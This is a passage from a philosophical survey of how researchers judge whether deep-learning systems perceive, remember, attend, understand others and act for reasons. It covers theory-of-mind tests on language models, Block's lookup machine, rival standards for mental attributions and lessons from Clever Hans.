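# How philosophers judge whether deep-learning systems perceive, remember, imagine, attend, understand others and act for reasons

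## The question and the networks it is asked about

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large artificial neural networks on examples instead of programming them rule by rule. Its systems label photographs, win at board games, write prose and operate other software. People describe them in words first used for humans and animals, saying that a car sees a cyclist or that an assistant remembers last week's conversation. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such words are ever literally true of a network. They also disagree about what evidence would show that they are, a familiar problem for psychologists who study infants and apes.

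In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested several language models, which are networks that predict text, on stories about people with false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% when completing a sentence about the bag's contents, and gave "chocolate" 99% when completing one about Sam's belief. Kosinski concluded that anyone who trusts such tests with children should credit the model with a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% as Sam's belief. Ullman argues that one such failure can outweigh many successes. For example, a machine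 that gets a hundred small products right but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Stronger models have not ended the argument. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 performed at adult level on questions about nested mental states, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied to Kosinski that the texts and human feedback used to train these models come from people who have a theory of mind, so the models might pass the tests by pattern recognition alone. They do not rule out the capacity, but they want converging evidence before accepting it. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found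 that more recent models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, cope better with altered stories. But they attribute the gain to finding the right solution more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

### Three questions

The claim that "the model understands what Sam believes" is hard to judge partly because it can answer three different questions: whether the system has the capacity, whether the system explains how human beings have it, and whether it is merely useful to talk as if the system had it.

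Asking whether a system has a capacity means asking what it can do across a range of situations, so a single success is weak evidence. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the dispute to two ideas of what "having" a theory of mind means. Some researchers require only that the model's answers match people's, while others require that the computations behind the answers match too. A stored multiplication table would meet the first standard but not the second, because it returns the same results as a person without having learned to multiply. Hu, Sosa and Ullman observe that most of the favourable evidence concerns answers, while critics use altered stories to argue that the computations differ, so both camps could be right. The stricter standard also seems to require more than the capacity, since a machine might reliably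 keep track of beliefs in a way that no human brain does.

The explanatory question is about human and animal minds, and the network is a tool for studying them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner pursues this question in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He neither assumes nor argues that current networks are intelligent, rational or conscious. He remarks that it would be confused to give a medal to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, because AlphaGo does not care whether it wins. He thinks we can still learn about ourselves from such systems in two ways. The modest way is a proof of concept. If a network acquires some abstract knowledge from experience alone, then such knowledge does not have to be innate. The bolder way requires the network's structure to really correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of abstraction, and it would show how people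 actually perform a task, not just how they might. The commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) likewise takes Buckner's first main claim to be about explaining human and animal faculties.

A network could have a cognitive capacity and explain very little about the human version of it. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, cites many experiments indicating that language models acquire sophisticated knowledge of syntax. He adds that most of these models are trained on far more words than any child hears. Such a model may well be competent in grammar, but it leaves open how children learn grammar from so many fewer words.

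Usefulness is the least demanding of the three. Somebody playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its king and knows how a bishop moves, without examining how the program works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. *EnactToM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that cooperate in a simulated environment, defines it as "predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and rational agency". Most people would say that such a description can be useful and still be false. Dennett came close to denying that there is a further fact to be wrong about, at least when the predictions succeed reliably and in all kinds of situations, so on his view the question of usefulness and the question of capacity nearly merge. This is already a dispute about the standard for an attribution, the claim that a mental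 word is true of a system.

### Function and experience

Mental words usually describe both what someone can do and what they experience. If Mary remembers her first school, she has kept some information about it and can use it, for example to find the building. We also tend to suppose that remembering feels like something to her, that an image or a feeling comes back. A functional definition identifies a capacity by what goes into it, what happens to the input and what the result enables the system to do. It leaves out conscious experience, which is how things seem or feel to the subject.

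There are good reasons to think that mental capacities and conscious experience can occur separately. A person with severe amnesia has lost much of what memory does but still has experiences. Conversely, much human mental work happens without our noticing it. On one of the definitions that de Haan and colleagues collect, theory of mind underlies both conscious and unconscious cognition. Philosophers have also imagined a "zombie", a being that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing, and have long disputed whether such a being is even possible. The study of networks needs only the weaker claim that, without some further theory, a test of what a system does is not a test of what it feels.

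One can ask whether a network remembers, in the functional sense, without asking whether it is conscious. De Haan and colleagues take this approach. They treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, and they set aside philosophical zombies. They rightly add that Ullman's objection still applies. GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent bag is a fault in its answers, which one can identify without any view about its inner life.

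Some philosophers would reject the separation because they hold that every mental act is essentially conscious, or that perception requires a living body in constant exchange with its surroundings. To them, a functional definition of perception describes something other than perception. Deep learning could still interest them, and Buckner draws on Lisa Miracchi's argument that we might learn from a network with no mental life which physical features of the brain make a difference to ours.

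### How deep networks work

An artificial neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection that it came through, adds up the products, and passes on a result:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total. The function f is a simple rule, very often one that passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear rule like this, any number of stacked layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

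The units are arranged in layers. An input layer takes in the data (say, the brightness of each point in a photograph), an output layer gives the answer, and the hidden layers between them do most of the processing. A network is "deep" if it has many hidden layers. Millière explains that depth lets a network build complex features from simpler ones in stages, so that an image network may respond to edges in its early layers and to whole objects in its late ones. Engineers also choose how to connect the units. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can detect a feature wherever it appears.

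Nobody sets the weights by hand. They begin as random numbers, and training corrects them. Suppose that a new network receives a picture of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 30%. The correct answer was 100%, and a formula turns the shortfall into a single number, the error E. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output through the layers and calculates, for each weight, how much E would change if that weight moved a little. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

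new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After millions of such corrections the network may classify pictures that were in no part of its training. The ingredients are old. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons in 1943, Frank Rosenblatt built one that learned to classify patterns in the 1950s, and backpropagation made the training of several layers practical in the 1980s. From the mid-2000s larger collections of data, faster computers and better training methods let engineers build on a much grander scale. GPT-3, a language model of 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

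Reinforcement learning can train a system without correct answers to compare its outputs with. The system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. A program that plays Go may gain one point for a win and lose one for a defeat, with no other reward, so it has to learn which of its two hundred moves contributed to the result.

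Language models mostly learn by error correction. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that partly encodes its possible meanings. The vectors pass through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, in which each position draws information from others in the text. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Since the text already contains the token that did come next, nobody has to label the data, and engineers can train the network on a large part of the internet.

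Further training turns this predictor into something people can use. Engineers train it on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters then judge its outputs, and reinforcement learning steers it towards the kind they prefer. "Reasoning" models get additional training to produce a long run of intermediate tokens before they answer, which helps with logic and mathematics. However, the written steps do not always reflect what produced the answer.

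Philosophers disagree about the capacities of deep-learning systems even though every multiplication these systems perform is open to inspection. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers who know the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective have not been able to predict what the models turn out to be able to do. From the objective, researchers can tell which outputs score well, but not how billions of weights have come to produce them. They can investigate this by inspecting or altering a network's internal states. Such mechanistic evidence has become a third resource alongside behaviour and design, but it is still patchy for any large model.

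Many current systems also convert images and sound into tokens and process them together with words. Models are also seldom used by themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of the state of a task and calls the model again until the task is done. The harness may store notes too. This matters when attributing abilities such as memory, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If an assistant warns a user about the nuts in a recipe because a stored file mentions her allergy, "it remembers" may be true only of the model together with the file.

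### Six capacities and where their names come from

Six capacities have drawn most of the philosophical attention. In plain functional terms:

- Perception is the capacity to pick up information about one's surroundings through senses or sensors and to recognise what is there.
- Memory is the capacity to keep information from earlier encounters and use it later.
- Imagination is the capacity to represent things and situations that are not present and may never have existed.
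- Attention is the capacity to select some of the available information for further use at the expense of the rest.
- Social cognition is the capacity to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to deal with them accordingly.
- Rational agency is the capacity to act for reasons, that is, to do something because of what speaks in favour of doing it.

Each of these sentences hides difficulties (a thermometer picks up information about its surroundings, and a diary keeps it), but they fix the topic.

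The list descends from much older ones. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have divided the mind into faculties, general-purpose powers that each do a characteristic kind of work on any subject. Ibn Sina had such a scheme in the eleventh century. John Locke assumed that the newborn mind had faculties such as memory; when he compared it to blank paper, he meant only that it lacked ideas. Buckner draws his own list from this tradition: perception, memory, imagination, attention, reflection, and sympathy or empathy. Acting for reasons is not a separate faculty on his list, since he expects rational thought to come from the others working together.

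Engineers adopted this vocabulary because they had run into the problems it names. A program that learns a video game by trial and error improves faster if it can store particular successes and look them up when a similar situation arises, and its designers call the store an episodic memory. Networks that generate new pictures invite comparison with imagination. Buckner thinks computer science has discovered empirically that networks need something like separate memory systems and control of attention to make flexible decisions in difficult environments. He may be right about the need, but a component's name reflects only the job its designers had in mind. The layers called "attention" in transformers, for example, would compute exactly the same thing under any other name.

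## What would make a mental word true of a machine

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for a mental word to be true of a network. Labelling one of the network's components with the word does not make it true. Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether a system's internal workings matter at all if it behaves as it should.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass for a person through an hour of typed conversation, roughly the test Alan Turing had proposed for machine intelligence. Its programmers list every message a judge could open with and write a sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every message the judge could send next, and continue until the hour is full. The machine only looks up the conversation so far in this list and prints the stored reply. Block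 thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many possible conversations. Suppose the judge has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and types ten at a time. There are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible first messages and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of three messages, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block needed only the idea of such a machine. If something could converse exactly as an intelligent person does without being intelligent, then intelligence does not consist in conversing that way.

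The machine would also pass tests that use altered stories like Ullman's, because its programmers anticipated every question and stored a reply to each. Asked about the opaque bag of popcorn, it prints a reply saying that Sam expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, it prints a different stored reply, saying that Sam expects popcorn.

### Being predictable as a thinker

Dennett and Donald Davidson tied mental states to interpretation. On this view, a system has a capacity if and only if treating it as a rational being with that capacity lets us predict its behaviour reliably in many kinds of situation. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). He denied that this made beliefs convenient fictions. Shevlin explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that Dennett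 thought the predictions succeed because they pick out "real patterns" that someone tracking only the physics would miss.

Davidson and David Lewis both asked how we could come to understand a complete stranger, whom Lewis called Karl. David Chalmers compares their answers in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). We start out knowing nothing of Karl's language, beliefs or desires, and look for an interpretation of all three together on which he mostly makes sense. Davidson lets the interpreter use only facts about Karl's behaviour, while Lewis allows all the physical facts, including what goes on in Karl's head.

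This difference decides whether Block's machine counts as a believer. Its replies make as much sense as Aunt Bertha's, so it meets Dennett's condition, read literally, and an interpreter who sees only behaviour has no grounds to disagree. Lewis's interpreter could open the machine, find the list and withdraw the interpretation. Davidson could reject the interpretation for another reason, because he later held that a speaker's words mean nothing without a history of dealings with the things they refer to. Dennett replied that the machine is impossible because its list would need far too many entries, so anything that gets through a long and searching conversation must work in some other way. This is a good reason to trust such conversations as evidence, but it does not show that having a belief consists in being predictable, which is the claim Block was attacking.

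The condition also seems too easy to meet. A chess computer meets it within its game, and Dennett accepted that. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, keeps the condition but uses it to define "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. A programmer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use, without settling any metaphysics first. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example, and complains that the account sidesteps the interesting question, which for Congdon includes experience. The complaint is unfair because Chalmers did not offer quasi-belief as an answer to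 that question.

### Dispositions to act, and perhaps to feel

A disposition is what something would do in suitable conditions. Fragile glass, for instance, would break if someone dropped it. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* applies this idea to belief, and it extends naturally to other mental words. On this view, a system has a capacity if and only if it is disposed, robustly and across a wide variety of situations, to act, reason and feel as something with that capacity characteristically does.

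Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert is just being disposed to act and react as extraverts do, however one's brain is wired. Similarly, if an alien recoiled from plaid dungarees, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who wore them, most of us would say it believed they were hideous, without asking about its nervous system. He adds that we care what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because we want to know what she would say, do and feel, for example if we gave her a pair for her birthday.

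The standard is easy to apply to a robot. Suppose a nursing assistant robot has put a patient's pills in the second drawer. If it remembers where they are, it will go straight to that drawer at pill time and tell a colleague where to look. If somebody has secretly moved them, it will still go to that drawer, find it empty, and ask who took them. On this account, remembering is the whole pattern, of which a single trip to the drawer is a small part.

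Schwitzgebel thinks that an entity with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between case of a believer. Because he expects lasting disagreement about which machines are conscious, he also defines "belief*", which requires a believer's behaviour and reasoning but not consciousness. A machine can have belief* about some topics and not others. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answered iron, then cobalt a few lines later. But he found models of that time very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

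Critics of the dispositional standard think a mental word names the cause of a pattern of behaviour, not the pattern itself. If Mary found her old school because she remembered the way, something in her presumably guided her steps. Schwitzgebel answers that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. That is true, but explaining why some glasses are fragile requires studying their structure, and psychologists want the same kind of explanation for memory.

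Block's machine makes the criticism harder to resist. On a purely behavioural version of the standard, it has every capacity that an hour of typed conversation can reveal. Schwitzgebel can call it an in-between case if it feels nothing, but it would still have beliefs*, just as a machine that worked out its answers would.

### The right role inside the system

Functionalists look at what happens between the input and the output. On their account, a system has a capacity if and only if it contains states that play the right causal role. This means that the right things produce the states, the states affect one another in the right way, and they lead to the right behaviour.

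Things made of different materials can play the same role. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare the mind with chess, which people can play on a wooden board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Any piece that starts in a pawn's place and moves as pawns move is a pawn, whatever it is made of. Multiple realisability is the corresponding claim that systems made of different materials can have the same mental state. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used it against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. It implies that running on silicon does not in principle stop a network from having mental states, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network plays the required role.

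Jerry Fodor and others also concluded that psychologists can study the mind without studying what it runs on. McGrath and Russin reject this. A player who knows the rules of chess can ignore what the pieces look like, but someone who has to work out the rules by watching will learn something from seeing that all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape. Psychologists have to work out the rules by watching, and so does anyone who wants to know what a network is doing.

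Many functionalists also require representations. Fodor took these to be internal symbols built from parts, as sentences are built from words. Anyone who can think that Sam trusts Mary can also think that Mary trusts Sam, and he explained this by supposing that both thoughts have the same parts. Nicholas Shea requires less in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For him, an internal state represents something if it corresponds to that thing and the system uses the correspondence to do its job. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in certain places. The connections between these cells mirror the layout of the places, which helps the rat choose a route. Learning from feedback can give a system a job in Shea's sense, so a trained network might have one.

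Block's machine meets neither requirement. It has one entry for the opaque bag and another for the transparent one, but no state that represents what Sam believes. An engineer could check this by changing one entry, which would change only one reply. In a system that keeps track of Sam's belief, changing the state that represents it should alter many replies, such as those about what Sam will say, what she will reach for and whether the contents will surprise her.

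A serious weakness of the functional standard is that nobody has settled how detailed the roles should be. If believing only requires an inner state that guides behaviour, a thermostat may believe that the room is cold. At the other extreme, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that it is part of the nature of belief that contrary evidence feels unpleasant and that beliefs left alone grow stronger with time. Language models would probably fail that test, but so might intelligent aliens. Shevlin suggests that the right level of detail depends on what one wants to explain. For example, vertebrate eyes use one type of light-sensitive cell and insect eyes another, so a theory of vertebrate vision should mention the type of cell, but a theory of animal vision should not.

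Shevlin also thinks that mental words differ in how much their use depends on the underlying mechanism. "Belief" is relatively shallow, because we apply it with little regard to mechanism, while "nausea" is deep. "Mental imagery" is fairly deep too. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they do well on tasks that involve rotating objects in the mind. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. If Shevlin is right, some mental words could apply to a network and others not, even if it matched human performance on the tests for all of them.

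Some critics deny that language models think on the basis of a general description of how they work. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge calls a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think, and others say that it only predicts the next word. Shevlin objects that almost any intelligent system can be described at several levels. A complete account of a network's matrix multiplications does not show that it never thinks, just as a complete account of a person's neurons would not show that she never thinks.

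A better argument for discounting what models say about their own minds is that people constantly mention their feelings, so a network trained on their writing will produce such remarks whether or not it has feelings. Some of what models say about themselves is also plainly false. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, an instance of its Claude model that was running a small vending business said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body.

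### A living body

Some philosophers think a system has a mental capacity if and only if it plays the right functional role and is also a living body, or at least has the physical powers through which a living brain produces a mind. They think the second condition matters more.

John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for matching Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. He concluded that running a program cannot produce understanding, because a program is only a set of rules for handling symbols. He thought that brains produce minds through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, but allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He also held that mental states cannot be about anything without consciousness.

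Evan Thompson ties mind to life. In *Mind in Life* (2007) he argues that a living cell must constantly rebuild itself to keep existing. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs sugar, so the sugar matters to it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, since its weights stay the same whether it answers well, badly or not at all. Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly connects minds with metabolism, the chemical activity by which organisms keep themselves going. Schwitzgebel lists him and the neuroscientist Anil Seth among those who hold biological or otherwise restrictive views, on which no familiar type of AI system could be conscious.

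Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object to including physical material in the definition of a capacity. If remembering requires living cells by definition, no experiment on a computer could bear on whether it remembers. A defender of the biological view can avoid this objection by presenting the need for living cells as a discovery. But then metabolism must contribute something to remembering that a machine would lack even if it stored, updated and used information just as Mary does. If the machine would lack experience, the biological view is mainly about consciousness and doesn't count against the machine having memory in the functional sense.

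Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, recall Stevan Harnad's remark that we could infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever having seen him. They think it reasonable to assume that something has a mind if it converses coherently over a long period, unless further evidence overturns the assumption. This is probably too generous, because Block's machine could also keep up such a correspondence. But in its case we overturn the assumption by looking inside the machine, and its lack of blood is irrelevant.

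Block's machine fails the biological standard, as most people would want, but every network now in use fails it for the same reason. So only the standard's functional requirement can help us distinguish a list of prepared answers from a process that works them out.

### Playing a part

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that, within the pretence, a system has a capacity if and only if the character has it. Similarly, a critic can correctly say that Hamlet hesitates, although Hamlet is fictional.

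This accounts for the blue blazer, which belongs to the shopkeeper the model was playing. It also explains some odder behaviour in games of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object may not have chosen one, and if the user has it produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Shanahan therefore describes such systems as playing a distribution of characters at once. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, though meaningful in the fiction.

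Shanahan and his co-authors recommend describing chatbots as playing roles, but they do not claim that nothing mental lies behind the role. Shevlin constructs a stronger view, on which nothing mental does, and raises a difficulty for it that Shanahan and his co-authors had also recognised. An actor who plays an angry man is not angry, but he intends to seem angry and knows how angry people behave. We can predict what characters in plays will do because someone with a mind has worked it out. Anyone who holds the stronger view needs to explain why a chatbot's character is so predictable if the chatbot has no mental states at all.

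When Block's machine plays Aunt Bertha, the minds behind the character are those of the programmers who wrote all her lines. Nobody wrote a language model's lines, though one could credit the millions of people whose texts went into its training, and compare the result to the Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing while seeing only a fragment of the rest. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted from voice to voice, but much less plausible for current assistants, which keep a stable personality while they search the web, examine new pictures and cooperate with other programs. Something in the system must make this possible. It might fall well short of an actor's beliefs and intentions, but calling it role-play does not explain what it is.

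### Why a trained network is a different case

A language model cannot be a smaller version of Block's machine, though critics sometimes speak as if it were. Block's machine needs a list of 10⁴⁰ entries for the judge's first message alone, while GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers, or weights. A network of that size cannot store a separate answer for every question, so it has to reuse the same weights for different ones. Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the product of training is "not a table of canned completions" but an approximation to how language continues from its context.

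Addition shows the benefit of compression. A list of sums for every pair of numbers up to ten digits long would have 10²⁰ entries. A child who learns a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a model with a general method for adding would be competent, even if no human had ever added that way. A model with only a list of sums would not be, like Ullman's machine that fails at 213 × 261.

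Neel Nanda and colleagues found a clear case in a small transformer that they trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. The network learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles, using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

which nobody had taught it. Millière and Rathkopf point out that memorised answers stayed in the network for a time alongside the general method and spoiled some of its results, until further training cleared them away. One and the same network can thus be partly a list and partly a method. GPT-3.5 may have been in a comparable state with stories about false beliefs, where it coped with the familiar version and went wrong when the bag became transparent.

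Compression also makes behaviour better evidence of a general process. A correct reply from Block's machine is no evidence of one, however novel the question, because somebody prepared the reply. When a network answers a wide range of questions unlike any in its training, the most likely explanation is that it uses some process common to many of them. That process would still need to be identified. A network could have a fully general method for continuing stories about bags and beliefs that tracks patterns in the wording rather than what the characters think.

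### Using the words before the question is settled

Researchers have to describe networks while these disputes go on. In 2019, Shevlin and the philosopher Marta Halina advised them in *Nature Machine Intelligence* to use "rich psychological terms" with care. "Theory of mind", for example, has a long history in research on children and apes, and readers who see it in a paper about a narrow program may assume the program does everything the phrase suggests. Shevlin and Halina favoured interdisciplinary work on such concepts, but wanted careful and consistent language in comparisons of artificial and biological intelligence. Lin similarly advises describing language models' abilities in functional terms and not treating fluent prose as evidence of beliefs or desires.

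Avoiding mental words altogether can also bias research. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recalls that students of animal behaviour in the last century avoided explaining it by beliefs or intentions because they wanted to be rigorous and feared anthropomorphism. Later researchers found complex cognition in apes, then in crows and parrots, and more recently in octopuses and honeybees. Their predecessors had not looked for it, partly because they avoided mental words. Grzankowski and colleagues propose that we may provisionally credit language models with states that require few metaphysical assumptions, such as knowledge and desire, but should be much slower to credit them with conscious experience. This fits Shevlin's view that some mental words are shallower than others, though which ones are shallower is still very much open to argument.

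Ali Boyle's idea of an investigative kind suggests a way to proceed without an agreed definition. As Millière and Rathkopf present it, researchers start with a human capacity as a template, but don't require every other system to share all its features. They might start from the fact that people remember particular events, then look for anything in an animal or a network that keeps information about single occasions and uses it later. Psychologists take a similar approach when they call the memory of scrub jays "episodic-like", which leaves open whether the birds relive anything. If what researchers find shares further features with human memory, they have reason to call it memory too. If it shares only some, they can revise their idea of memory or divide it in two.

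A search with no necessary conditions can still fail, because resemblance alone doesn't justify using the human word. The word must also help us predict what a network can do. If features that occur together in people keep turning up separately in networks, we will learn very little about what else a network can do from hearing that it "remembers". Millière and Rathkopf think the search may well end in a new set of categories, fitted to what machines do well and badly. Some of the old questions about whether a network "really" remembers would then have no useful answer.

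## From test results to capacities

In 1904 many educated Germans believed that a horse named Clever Hans could do arithmetic. People asked him to add numbers, read a clock, recognise playing cards or identify the composer of a piece of music, and he answered by tapping a hoof. He answered correctly even when his trainer was away, which seemed to rule out trickery, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 lecture at the AI conference NeurIPS. She thinks people who test AI systems should learn from the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who found out what Hans was doing.

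When Pfungst varied the conditions, Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if he could not see the questioner's face. In 1907 Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching for slight changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners did not seem to control these expressions, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them. Hans's correct answers therefore came from a remarkable capacity for reading faces.

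A horse that can add and a horse that reads faces will both tap seven times when somebody who knows the answer asks for three plus four. Asking a thousand more sums in the same way would not distinguish the two, so Pfungst had to find situations in which they would behave differently. Psychologists who study animals apply a rule called Morgan's Canon to such cases. As Buckner explains in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, it forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one, such as a reflex or a simple association, would explain it fairly well.

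### Performance and competence

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished performance from competence, which helps to describe what went wrong with Hans. Millière and Rathkopf define the terms in a way that fits machines as well as people. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, and a competent student who panics may perform badly.

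Most researchers accept both halves of this when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models almost always apply only the first half, looking for hidden incompetence behind good results but not for hidden competence behind bad ones. They suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid anthropomorphic bias, which is crediting a system with human qualities without sufficient evidence. Some critics also use Chomsky's distinction to argue that language models are irrelevant to linguistics because they capture only how people use language, not the competence behind it. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) suggests that this conclusion may be premature, since carefully controlled experiments on such models could help test theories of linguistic competence.

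A test may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it doesn't accurately measure the general ability it is meant to measure. A medical licensing exam may have construct validity for human candidates, because people who pass can usually do many related things that the exam leaves out. But as Mitchell points out, the questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may have pieced together answers from similar questions or exploited accidental clues in the wording. The exam could then be a poor test of models even if it is a good test of doctors and both get the same mark.

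It can take years to find out what a test measures. Mitchell illustrates this with a study of infants, because tests of AI systems rarely get as much scrutiny as that study did. In 2007, a group of psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which a circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the psychologists concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012, another group noticed that the circle had bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the infants preferred the square. When it bounced in both episodes, the infants split evenly. The lead author of the first study replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a replication of the original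 study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

### Comparing like with like

Failing a test does not always show that a capacity is missing. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he inferred that they do not know that hidden things still exist. Many later psychologists disagreed, because babies might forget about the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it. Similarly, babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but that might only show that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists tested them without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them objects that floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence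 in human–machine comparisons*, says they knew about gravity all along. Longer staring is weak evidence for that, but the experiment does show that dropping toys is a poor reason to deny it.

Making allowances can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps they just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. The experiment made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

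Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way, so that the result does not depend on a limitation unrelated to the capacity being tested. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, such as blurred vision, or give people the machine's limitations, such as a fixed list of permitted answers. Both adjustments make some of the networks' mistakes with doctored images look less strange. Researchers can also give each side a task that suits it. In one experiment, researchers tested people to pick small patches of photographs that they could still recognise, such as one showing an aeroplane's cockpit and a wheel. When the patches were made any smaller, people's accuracy fell sharply but networks' accuracy fell only gradually, and some researchers concluded that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. When Christina Funke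 and colleagues picked patches by testing the network instead, its accuracy also fell sharply. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but this difference is much smaller than the one the researchers had claimed.

In 2020, Firestone gave an example of a difference between people and convolutional networks that remains when the two are compared fairly. Nine such networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one was inside the other, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Blurred vision could not explain this, and neither could the available answers, since people and networks chose between the same two.

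### How a capable model can fail

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the tested capacity. An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure outside that capacity, such as the student's panic. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that affect language models.

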